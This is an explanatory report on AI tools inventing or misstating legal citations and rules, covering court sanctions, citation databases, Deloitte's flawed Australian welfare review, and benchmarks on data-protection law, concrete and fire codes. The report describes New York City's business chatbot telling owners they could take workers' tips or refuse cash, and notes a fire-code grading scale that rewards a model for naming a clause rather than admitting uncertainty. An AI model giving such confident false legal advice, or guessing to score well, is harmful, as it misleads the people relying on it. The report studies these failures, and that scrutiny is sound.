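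| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Did not fully accept responsibility | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both wrote that candor would probably or possibly have led to a lighter penalty, as Castel had in 2023. Much of the penalty is for the lack of candor that followed the original error, so the amount is a poor guide to how seriously a court takes the error itself.

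In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly. The judge had already imposed case-terminating sanctions, which end a case without a decision on its merits. Under such sanctions, a client can lose the case because of a brief the client probably never read. Rule 11 limits sanctions to what deterrence requires, so a judge who ends a case this way needs a reason why a fine would not be enough.

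In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of the rules of professional conduct over one brief but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who files on behalf of colleagues from elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge still found him in breach, so receiving a document late evidently does not excuse the person who files it. LoDuca had also filed another lawyer's work, but he later lied to the court to get more time.

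On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes events much like those in *Mata*. The lawyer had sued the city of Cleveland for a client and filed a brief that cited four cases that do not exist. When the federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases, with different courts, different years or slightly different names, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The judge also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases. He fined her $7,500 but declined to hold her client in contempt.

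The invented cases were only part of the reason for the suspension. The complaint covered five client matters, and one, a neglected dispute over a roof, had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By her disciplinary hearing she had paid nothing toward the $7,500, although she had agreed to pay $250 a month. The decision therefore does not establish that four invented cases alone would get an Ohio lawyer suspended.

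The most severe penalties have grown much faster than the typical one. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in a public database of such cases, and only 158 of them listed a dollar figure above $1. The median was $3,000, less than the *Mata* penalty of 2023. These dollar figures mix penalties with awards of the other side's fees, which can be far larger. Lawyers who read only the headlines will overestimate the usual fine, but perhaps not the damage to a career, since 116 entries recorded a professional sanction.

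### Invented citations in judges' own orders

False citations have also appeared in judges' work. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court of Justice quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from case law, according to Charlotin's database of legal decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H.C. v. Contreras*, for which the database lists both a lawyer and a judge as sources of the hallucinated material.

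A lawyer's false citation can end up in a court order because in many American state courts the winning side drafts the order and the judge signs it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated an order in a divorce case that relied on two fictitious decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. The error can also start in the judge's office. The federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew faulty rulings and, in letters to Senator Charles Grassley in October 2025, attributed them to staff who had used ChatGPT and Perplexity.

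An invented case becomes harder to recognize once it appears in a real ruling, because a search for its name now leads to a genuine court document. Castel attached the entire fake *Varghese* opinion to his order so that readers could see it. Publishers have had to decide how to mark such names, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses. Charlotin quotes an editor's note to one Tennessee decision explaining that the invalid citations remain because they are part of the official record, but that their links have been removed.

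### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. According to Vaquill, his site listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the total was above 2,000 and still growing as of November 17, and that most of the cases involved people without a lawyer.

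Growth has been steadier in 2026 than the totals suggest. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 cases in late December 2025, with five or six new ones a day. Charlotin's count had reached 1,455 by May 17, 2026. It grew by about five cases a day both before that date and from then until October. Some additions are older decisions found late, so this is only roughly the rate at which courts issue them.

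The number of entries in the list involving American lawyers has risen more clearly. Vaquill counted 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. People representing themselves accounted for another 885 over the whole period.

Most entries in Charlotin's list concern invented court decisions. Two blocks of 50 consecutive entries, one from November 2025 and one from late May 2026, give a rough idea of the proportions. Of the 100 entries, 76 record fabricated case law and eight record a fabricated "legal norm", his category for statutes, rules and the like. Four of the eight also involve invented cases. Lawyers were responsible for two of the eight and self-represented people for six.

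Two of the cases involved lawyers. In *Small Moves Canada Inc. v. Garner*, before a tribunal in British Columbia, a lawyer based fraud claims on the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". The province has a Fraudulent Conveyance Act but no Fraudulent Transactions Act, and the tribunal declined to consider the claims. In *Cork v Smith*, in the Chancery courts in England, a lawyer relied on three legal norms that do not exist and misrepresented a real one. The judge publicly criticized the lawyer and referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator. One of the litigants without lawyers, in *McNae v. ARAG Insurance Company* in Washington State, cited an invented norm and an invented case. The judge struck the filing and imposed a $100 penalty.

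The same 100 entries contain only four misrepresentations of a real legal norm. In the Colombian test of 15 models, citations to real sources that did not support the claim outnumbered invented ones by about 28 to 1. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because lawyers may correct some errors before filing and the Colombian figures include court rulings. But a difference this large suggests that judges seldom notice a false account of a real statute, or seldom attribute it to AI. They also have less reason to write about one than about an invented statute, which is plainly improper. A wrong reading of a real statute looks like an ordinary bad argument, and Castel noted that a merely incorrect statement of law does not violate Rule 11.

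The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. It also includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case in Charlotin's list, the judge pointed out that the other side had no lawyer to alert the court to the false citations, so the court had to find them itself. If the court had been busier or the citations better disguised, the case might never have entered the list.

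This affects conclusions about who makes the errors. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 American cases from the database up to October 2025 and found that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may well check less, or have worse research subscriptions, as Schwartz did. But large firms may catch more errors before filing, and the sample has no data on how much each group files or how often it uses AI.

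AI use is often inferred. By Vaquill's count, the tool is only "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries on American lawyers. When a tool was named, it was usually ChatGPT, though products sold to lawyers were named too. At least one entry may not belong in the list. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the lawyers first blamed false citations on typing errors and poor eyesight. The Missouri judge rejected that explanation but later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source.

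Other counts use other definitions. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of at least 25 cases in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Some of these involve nonexistent statutes, but one is unrelated to citations: a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write an emotional statement for a victim's family. For Canada, Macintosh Zheng (2026) counted the invented authorities themselves and found at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. That is nearly two per decision, so a count of decisions will understate the number of false citations.

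### Expert reports

Expert witnesses cite scientific articles more often than laws, but a language model invents both in the same way. The legal question is different because the court has to decide whether the expert's evidence is reliable enough to use, and does not need to punish the expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires American judges to exclude unreliable expert testimony.

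In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota was defending a law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. One of its experts, a specialist in AI and misinformation, used a language model to help draft a declaration that cited nonexistent academic articles. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected version. Sharp quotes her remark on the irony of an expert on the dangers of AI being misled by AI in a case about those dangers. The expert had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury. Provinzino was deciding a preliminary motion without a jury, so she had to judge his credibility herself, and she concluded that the false citations had destroyed it despite his plausible explanation.

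Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen took a narrower approach in May 2025 in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in California. A data scientist at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had cited a real article in her declaration. One of the company's lawyers used Claude to format the reference, and the result had the wrong title and authors. The judge struck the passage that relied on the article but kept the rest of the declaration, because the article existed and supported only one point. She also counted the error against the witness's credibility, although a lawyer had introduced it.

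The most serious consequences so far came in *LeDoux v. Outliers, Inc.*, a case in federal court in Tacoma, Washington. *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, on the state bar association's blog NWSidebar, describes three orders in the case from 2026. In January the judge excluded one group of experts on procedural grounds and noted that at least one of their reports contained hallucinated citations. In July he sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings. She conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools she did not understand how to use. The experts had apparently not checked the citations.

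In August the court excluded another expert because it found that the invented citations in his report made his opinions inherently unreliable. The plaintiff needed the report to resist summary judgment, in which a court rules without a trial against a party that lacks the evidence to win. Without the expert, the plaintiff did not have enough evidence, and the court permanently dismissed the claims. The exclusion therefore harmed the client, whereas a fine would have fallen on the lawyer.

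A judge can also admit the report and leave the false citation to cross-examination, which the US Supreme Court described in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) as a traditional way to attack shaky but admissible evidence. This makes most sense when the expert's opinion rests on measurements or tests that others can check, and the false citation is incidental. It is harder to justify when the expert is surveying the literature, because the citations are then most of the evidence. Cross-examination also works only if the opposing side has found the error.

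Courts that control an expert's fee can also reduce it. In November 2025, the Regional Court of Darmstadt in Germany cut an expert's fee to zero over a submission it treated as AI-generated, according to Charlotin. Unlike the exclusion in *LeDoux*, which mainly affected the client, this penalty affects only the expert.

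## Wrong provisions in compliance, tax and consulting work

The opposing lawyer and the judge both have a reason to look up the citations in a court filing. A company's privacy policy, a tax memo or a consultant's report usually goes only to colleagues or clients who wanted it because they did not know the rule themselves, and most of them will act on the conclusion without opening the cited section.

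The error can then spread to other documents and systems. Suppose a safety manager asks a chatbot when the company must report a hospitalization, and gets OSHA's old three-employee rule. The manager writes it into the accident procedure, a colleague copies the procedure into a training course, and a programmer sets the incident software to send an alert at the third admission. The section number, 1904.39, is correct, and by this stage nobody is looking at it. The procedure seems to work until a single employee is hospitalized and the company misses the 24-hour reporting deadline.

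A judge will object to an invented case even if the brief states the law correctly. In compliance work, an organization's actions matter more than its citations. A wrong article number may never hurt anyone if the policy gives the right deadline, but a wrong deadline can put the organization in breach every time someone follows the policy.

### A test on European and Saudi data-protection law

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Noura Suliman Alrajeh tested whether freely accessible models can identify which article of a data-protection law covers a given duty, a routine question for compliance staff. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has 99 articles and is discussed on a vast number of web pages. The Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is newer, has 43 articles and gets far less coverage. It also leaves deadlines to separate regulations, much as Congress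 left the reporting deadline to OSHA.

The benchmark has 120 questions, 60 on each law. For each law, 24 questions ask which article governs a matter, such as sending data abroad. Another 18 ask for a yes or no, and half of those pair an article with the wrong subject. One asks whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs breach notification, when that article is about moving one's data to another service. The remaining 18 are traps about rules that the law does not contain, such as a five-year limit on keeping data or fixed compensation of 500 euros.

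Every question exists in Arabic and English, which makes 240 prompts per model and 720 in total across the three models. Under the instructions, the models had to answer only from the law's actual articles, but could reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure. Limits on free use cut the experiment short in July 2026, so Alrajeh collected only 372 responses: 164 from Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 153 from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 55 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

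| Model | Law | Correct, all questions | False citation, all questions | Correct, direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | GDPR | 89% | 2% | 100% |
| Nemotron | Saudi law | 29% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS | GDPR | 91% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS | Saudi law | 32% | 38% | 7% |
| Gemini | GDPR | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini | Saudi law | 46% | 42% | 40% |

On the direct questions, the models named the right GDPR article 94 to 100 percent of the time and the right Saudi article 7 to 40 percent of the time. GPT-OSS did only slightly better than a random guess among 43 articles, which would be right about 2 percent of the time, and it rarely answered that it did not know. Across the three models, 60 to 77 percent of the answers to direct questions about the Saudi articles were false citations.

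Alrajeh calls any citation to a wrong, nonexistent or repealed article a fabrication. But the models mostly cited article numbers that exist in the Saudi law, so under a stricter definition most of these errors were misrepresentations, not fabrications.

Alrajeh expected the models to do worse in Arabic, but found no clear effect of language. Nemotron and Gemini scored somewhat higher in English and GPT-OSS somewhat higher in Arabic, but the margins of error overlapped widely. On the traps, the rate of false citations was 30 percent in English and 31 percent in Arabic. A compliance officer in Riyadh therefore has little reason to expect better answers from switching to English. Alrajeh attributes the gap between the two laws to how much of each the models saw in training. This fits the theory that models guess at facts they have rarely seen, but comparing two laws cannot prove it, because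 the laws also differ in age and structure.

The models correctly abstained on 89 percent of the GDPR traps and 50 percent of the Saudi ones. Some Saudi traps were questions about which article of the law sets a deadline that appears only in the regulations, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach. The models named an article anyway in 67 percent of the responses. Anyone who copied such an answer would have the correct deadline but would check the law for changes instead of the regulations.

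The 67 percent figure represents only six of nine responses. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 88 percent, which includes the 48 percent overall rate of false citations on Saudi traps, so the study does not show that models confuse laws with regulations more often than they fail on other traps. Models invented content in two of four responses to a question about the repealed Article 32, but four responses are too few to give a useful rate.

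The models also stated how confident they were, but this did little to identify false citations. They gave 91 percent of their false citations a confidence of 0.8 or more. The average was 0.91 for false citations and 0.95 for correct answers, so a threshold high enough to remove most of the false ones would also remove many correct ones. Asking a model to confirm an article number was not much better. In the yes-or-no questions, the models accepted 19 percent of the wrong pairings and confirmed only 58 percent of the correct ones.

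On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40 percent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common mistake was being off by one article. Random wrong guesses would land that close at most about 14 percent of the time, so the models could apparently place a subject in roughly the right part of the law. Neighboring articles tend to cover related matters, so this error is hard to notice for a reader who only skims the law.

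In the other pattern, the models repeatedly cited a few articles for unrelated subjects. They wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people about the use of their data, 12 times, and Article 7, on making consent a condition, 10 times. Articles 13 and 7 of the GDPR cover similar subjects, which may have made these numbers more familiar to the models, though Alrajeh did not test this. The models did not simply transfer the GDPR's numbering, since none of their 15 responses to traps about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law lacks gave the GDPR's article number.

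These results come from free models answering from memory. Gemini ran with its reasoning switched off, and it answered so few prompts that its 40 percent on direct Saudi questions is probably based on about ten answers. One researcher verified the answer key. Stronger models may do far better on less-covered law, as GPT-5.4 did on Colombian law. But small firms and public offices often use free models, and a good score on the GDPR would mislead them about how those models handle another country's law.

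### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, made several kinds of citation error in a 2025 review for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The review examined the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that suspends or cuts unemployed people's welfare payments when they miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte's tasks included comparing the system's code with the legislation, though it stated that its work was not legal advice. The department has released much of its correspondence with the firm, so outsiders can see who checked what.

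A footnote in Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), issued in June, cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The same reference appeared in the Final Report of July 4. Department staff later recorded that these sections do not exist. The numbers look plausible because the Act has sections 42U and 42Z. In the September version, Deloitte cited sections 41AC to 42Z instead. Deloitte did not say in its letters whether AI produced the original footnote, so it may have been a human mistake.

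The Final Report also misquoted the court in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's 2019 order, but the order contains neither those sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte also cited paragraph 30 for a quotation that comes from paragraph 9, and in three places gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. The department learned of these errors on August 27 from a query by a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*.

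Most of the invented references in the Deloitte report were academic, which is a different problem from inventing law because organizations don't have to comply with scholarship. The report cited a nonexistent book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford six times, with varying page numbers. It also cited a nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The invented legal material consisted of one set of statutory sections and one court quotation.

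Deloitte explained the cause in a letter to the Department of Finance on September 2. Its staff had put a prepared summary of *Amato* into generative AI tools and asked for a shorter one. They had also given the tools the full source list and the draft citations, with an instruction to "complete" them according to a style guide. A model filling in a missing page or title may supply a likely one from memory, even if the task looks like formatting. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the employment department, its chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

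The client had also looked at the references before publication. On July 1, a department official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. None concerned whether a source existed. The errors came to light in August because Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, read the published report and alerted the media, according to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). His expertise probably helped him notice them.

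Deloitte first responded on August 22 with a draft press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources, and sent the department a list of corrections the same day. The list replaced all six citations to the nonexistent Crawford book with one real chapter that she had co-written, without giving page numbers. It replaced the Adams article, on choice and responsibility in social security, with one about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. The change of subject suggests that someone had looked for a source to fit a sentence already written.

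The department then checked the references, and its list shows how hard this is to do by hand. Staff marked the number of a 2017 Ombudsman's report as wrong in three footnotes but accurate in two others that gave the same number. They also accepted a citation in the Statement of Assurance that placed a Carney article in the wrong law journal, an error Deloitte corrected in September. For most entries, they recorded whether they could find the source but not whether it supported the report's claim. The journalist raised that second question, objecting that Deloitte had used Carney's work to justify a modular design although Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the apparent conflict "largely academic" and "misguided".

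Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true of the findings about software, which came from code, documents and interviews, but it is harder to accept for the legal discussion, where *Amato* was part of the argument. If Deloitte could replace six citations without changing a sentence, those citations had not been the basis for the sentences. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations told the firm that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis. The department also disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told the department AI was the cause. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analyzing code, and Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling the client about other uses.

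The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment, A$97,587.11 of a contract worth about A$440,000, and CFO Dive reported that the firm had refunded over A$97,000. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a full review of both documents before the corrected versions came out in September. Another corrected report replaced the September version on February 3, 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025, since updated). The page does not describe the changes, which may be unrelated to citations.

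Fortune (2025) reported that a second Deloitte report, for a Canadian provincial government, came under scrutiny in November 2025. The problem was again invented research rather than rules.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City's chatbot for business owners misstated real laws. The city launched it in October 2023 on Microsoft's cloud platform as a source of trusted government information on running a business. When journalists at The Markup and THE CITY questioned it in March 2024, it advised them to break the law. As The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts, it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also said a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

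The false statement that cashless shops are legal was fluent and cited no invented section number that a careful shop owner could have looked up and failed to find. It also came from a city website, where a shop owner would normally go to check what someone else had said.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while conceding that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a warning that users should double-check the answers through the links provided and not treat them as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup (2024). This left the checking to business owners who were poorly placed to do it, because they were asking about rules they didn't know. The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept.

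The chatbot stayed online for nearly two years after the first reports. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving to help close a $12 billion budget gap. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. The city had taken it down by February 4. The number of businesses that followed its advice is unknown, and a restaurant that kept part of its workers' tips would have had little reason to report itself.

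### Tax, accounting, medicines and workplace safety

Outsiders could find the errors in Canberra and New York because the Canberra document was public and anyone could question the New York chatbot. Most compliance work is private, so publicly documented cases should be much rarer in tax, accounting, medicines and workplace safety than in litigation, however common the errors are. Charlotin's database would not fill this gap, because a wrong section cited in a tax memo can appear there only after a dispute reaches a judge who mentions the error.

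A tax return consists mostly of figures. The memo citing the sections that justify a deduction stays in the adviser's files unless the tax authority asks for it. If the authority rejects the deduction, the client pays the tax and perhaps a penalty, but no one can tell from these payments whether the adviser misread the section or a model made it up. Accountants' working papers are also private. A company that applied the wrong paragraph of an accounting standard can correct its accounts without explaining where the paragraph number came from.

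Drug companies keep their internal procedures and much of their correspondence with regulators confidential. If a regulator queries a wrong reference, the company can fix it before the error becomes public. In workplace safety, an inspector who penalizes an employer for failing to report an amputation doesn't need to find out whether the employer's procedure came from a chatbot.

A firm that finds an invented provision in its own past advice may have to tell the client, but it has no reason to tell the public, and disclosure could invite a negligence claim. Even a large client may not know how many such errors it has received. According to the *Australian Financial Review*'s *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the previous year to ask about the quality of the firm's work. It also asked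 Deloitte what it had done to ensure similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere".

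## Building codes and engineering standards

When an engineer gets a rule wrong, the error usually appears in a drawing as a wrong number, such as a door width or the thickness of concrete over a steel bar. The builder works from that number and never needs to see the clause behind it. A language model can cite a real clause and still get the number wrong, and the way codes and standards are written makes this error easy to make.

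### What makes codes and standards difficult

Several editions of a standard are often in force at once. OSHA, for example, accepts three editions of the helmet standard. Even a year in the title may not show which text applies. Hong Kong's fire code is called the Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011, but *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 2024 English version.

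The rules also depend on the place and the type of building. American states and cities commonly adopt a model code written by a private organization and then amend it, often without changing the section numbers. According to the City of Seattle, the Seattle Residential Code covers houses and townhouses, while the more complex Seattle Building Code covers larger buildings. A language model's training text may include many local versions of the same section, and the model cannot reliably select the right one unless the user names the place.

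Many requirements are in tables, where a number can't be interpreted without its row, column and footnotes. Others depend on exceptions a few paragraphs away, like the highway exemption in OSHA's reporting rule. A code may also require a door or a cable to pass a test described in another standard, which relies on a third for the test equipment. Each document has its own editions, so an engineer can cite the code correctly and still use the wrong version of the test.

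Publishers sell much of the text of building codes and engineering standards. The International Code Council, which writes model codes used across the United States, offers a paid subscription that includes an AI assistant for looking up code sections. Text behind a paywall is less likely to be in an AI model's training data, and models make more mistakes about facts that rarely appear in that data. The effect of paywalls is hard to measure because developers seldom disclose what they train on. Paywalls can't fully explain the mistakes, since Hong Kong's Buildings Department puts its fire code online for free and models still made many mistakes about it.

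### One table, four answers

A table from China's code for concrete structures shows how a correct citation can come with a wrong dimension. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese test of models on architecture, engineering and construction, reproduces it as Table 8.2.1. The table sets the minimum concrete cover, the layer that protects the steel bars from rust, for surroundings ranging from mild to harsh.

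| Environmental category | Slabs, walls, shells | Beams, columns, trusses |
|---|---|---|
| I | 15 mm | 20 mm |
| IIa | 20 mm | 25 mm |
| IIb | 25 mm | 35 mm |
| IIIa | 30 mm | 40 mm |
| IIIb | 40 mm | 50 mm |

A note under the table adds 5 mm if the concrete's strength grade is C25 or lower. A beam of C25 concrete in category IIb therefore needs 40 mm. An engineer who misses the note will specify 35 mm, and one who also reads the column for slabs will specify 25 mm. In Liang and colleagues' example, a model answering from memory chose 30 mm, which is correct for a slab in category IIb or a beam in category IIa. The model may have confused the two columns or the two categories, or it may have guessed.

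All four answers would cite Table 8.2.1, so an existence check would pass them all. A crude support check that looked for the stated figure in the row for IIb would accept 25 mm and 35 mm but reject 40 mm, the only correct answer, because that number doesn't appear in the row.

A new edition or a local amendment can cause the same error. Suppose a city raised the 35 mm minimum to 45 mm but kept the table's number. An engineer using the national text would cite Table 8.2.1 and leave the beam 10 mm short of the city's requirement.

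### AECBench and the trouble with tables

Liang and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 4,800 questions. Engineers wrote most of the questions, and the rest came from licensing exams. Every model scored at least 95 percent on technical terms, but scores were much lower on code provisions, especially those in tables. The averages below are for multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

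| Task | Rule in ordinary text, from memory | Rule in a table, from memory | Table supplied as HTML | Table supplied as prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret a provision | 69% | 45% | 73% | 99% |
| Make a design decision | 69% | 41% | 68% | 87% |

For the last two columns, the researchers gave the model the table's content, either as HTML, the markup language of web pages, which GPT-4.1 produced from an image of the table, or as sentences written by experts. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had never properly learned what the tables contain, and that the HTML did worse than the prose because the conversion garbled complex layouts, such as cells that span several columns.

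The prose may also have made the task unfairly easy. In the printed example, the experts' text gives only the rule for beams in category IIb and the note about weak concrete, so the model did not have to find the right row and column, which is where an engineer in a hurry would go wrong. The 99 percent is therefore closer to a measure of simple addition (5 plus 35) than of the ability to use a code table.

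Checking a whole design was harder. The models had to calculate whether a design with several parameters broke the code and pick the right reason from four options. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent.

A model may also give the correct value when asked for it directly but use the wrong one in a report. When asked for the seismic fortification intensity of Wuhan's Jiang'an District (the official level of earthquake that buildings there must withstand), one model correctly answered 6 degrees. But it used 7 in a full design report for a building in the same district. This error is on the safe side, since 7 is the stricter level, but it shows that an engineer can't verify a draft by asking the model about each value separately.

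Codes sometimes conflict. The answer to one draft question, about a university teaching building in Shanghai, depended on whether a university counts as a "school", which has to meet stricter earthquake rules. China's earthquake law appears to include universities, while the standard on classifying buildings covers only institutions below that level. The reviewers made the question fair by changing the university to a primary school. An engineer designing a university building would still face the conflict, and could cite a real provision for either answer.

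After finding the right limit, someone must still decide whether the design meets it. In *PS-HalluBench*, a test on electrical power systems, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) gave ten models the operating limits of a network and asked which ones the network violated. Without calculation software, the models were right 22 percent of the time on average, and the best model, GPT-5.4, was right 62.5 percent of the time.

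### The Hong Kong fire code

Qiu and colleagues compiled 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions on the Hong Kong code, in the style of the local architects' exam. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer corrected them. The researchers kept only those that two expert reviewers both thought valid. They then tested 12 models, some of which, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now well behind the best available.

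On the multiple-choice questions, xAI's Grok-4 scored highest, at 90 percent, possibly helped by its ability to search the web. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89 percent and Claude 86 percent, while the weakest model, the small DeepSeek-7B, scored 66 percent. These scores come from prompts that named Hong Kong and its code. When the prompt left both out, Grok-4 dropped to 84 percent and Claude to 81 percent, and 12 of the 14 test runs scored lower (two models ran in two modes each).

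Gemini still scored 86 percent without being told which city's rules applied, so many of the questions must be answerable with general fire-safety sense. One question is whether an escape route may go through a locked storeroom containing paper and solvents, which takes little knowledge of Hong Kong law to answer. The 90 percent score is therefore weak evidence that a model can accurately give the requirements of a particular clause of the code.

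The prompt also used the code's 2011 title, while the answer key was based on the 2024 version. If a question concerned a clause that had changed between the two, a model that reproduced the 2011 text perfectly would have been marked wrong.

The open questions are closer to real work. In one, the model must decide whether a restaurant for about 80 people can have a main door that swings inward to keep the sidewalk clear. It can't, because a door serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape. Architects and fire engineers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, they chose a description of its accuracy, and each description had a fixed score. The examples in the table are invented to show how the scale might apply to the restaurant question.

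| Description | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 100% | The door must open outward because it serves more than 30 people |
| Minor inaccuracy | 90% | The same, with a small slip about how to keep the sidewalk clear |
| Irrelevant but real clause | 80% | The same, citing a clause about corridor walls |
| Critical information missing | 60% | The door should open outward, with no mention of the 30-person limit |
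| Fabricated content | 30% | The same as the first answer, citing a clause that does not exist |
| Fundamental misunderstanding | 0% | The door may open inward |

The average accuracy was 65.9 percent for Claude, 64.1 percent for Gemini with extended reasoning and 61.9 percent without it, 57.6 percent for GPT-4.1, and 57.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These figures are average scores, not the share of answers that were right. A model would average 60 percent if every answer left out something critical, or if 43 percent of its answers were perfect and 57 percent contained fabrications. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major issues, meaning a score of 80 percent or below, but the averages don't show how many contained an invented clause.

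The gap between 80 and 30 percent makes sense for an examiner, who may reasonably prefer a candidate who cites the wrong clause to one who invents a clause. The ranking is less useful to an engineer who has to catch the error, because an invented clause is easier to detect than a real one cited wrongly.

The scale also gives models a reason to cite something. Raters scored clarity separately, and an answer without clause references or reasoning could get at most 50 percent for clarity. Citing a real but irrelevant clause lowers the accuracy score by 20 points, so a model that isn't sure of the clause may still score higher by naming one. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in general benchmarks.

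The researchers removed 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed so strongly about the answers, so the averages come from the other 68. Agreement between raters was still only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. Qiu and colleagues note that even the Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways, and that some raters became more skeptical once they knew the text came from an AI, and often gave lower scores as a result.

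Removing the 32 disputed questions makes the average easier to interpret, but it also removes the kind of question that clients pay experienced engineers to answer. Two experts had approved all 32 beforehand, along with their reference answers. If professionals can't agree on whether an answer fits the code, there is no agreed answer for an automated support check to use.

Qiu and colleagues also used software to score the answers on four standard measures of how closely a text resembles the reference answer. None of the measures correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy ratings, so they could not replace the experts. Three correlated moderately with the clarity ratings. The experts rated every model higher for clarity than for accuracy.

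### "Shall", "should" and lists of references

In a technical standard, "shall" creates an obligation, "should" gives a recommendation and "may" gives permission, while the normative references list the other standards that a user has to apply. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models notice mistakes in this wording and these references. The test used 488 Chinese national standards with 7,306 planted errors, about 15 in each. The models had the full text, so the test measured careful reading rather than memory.

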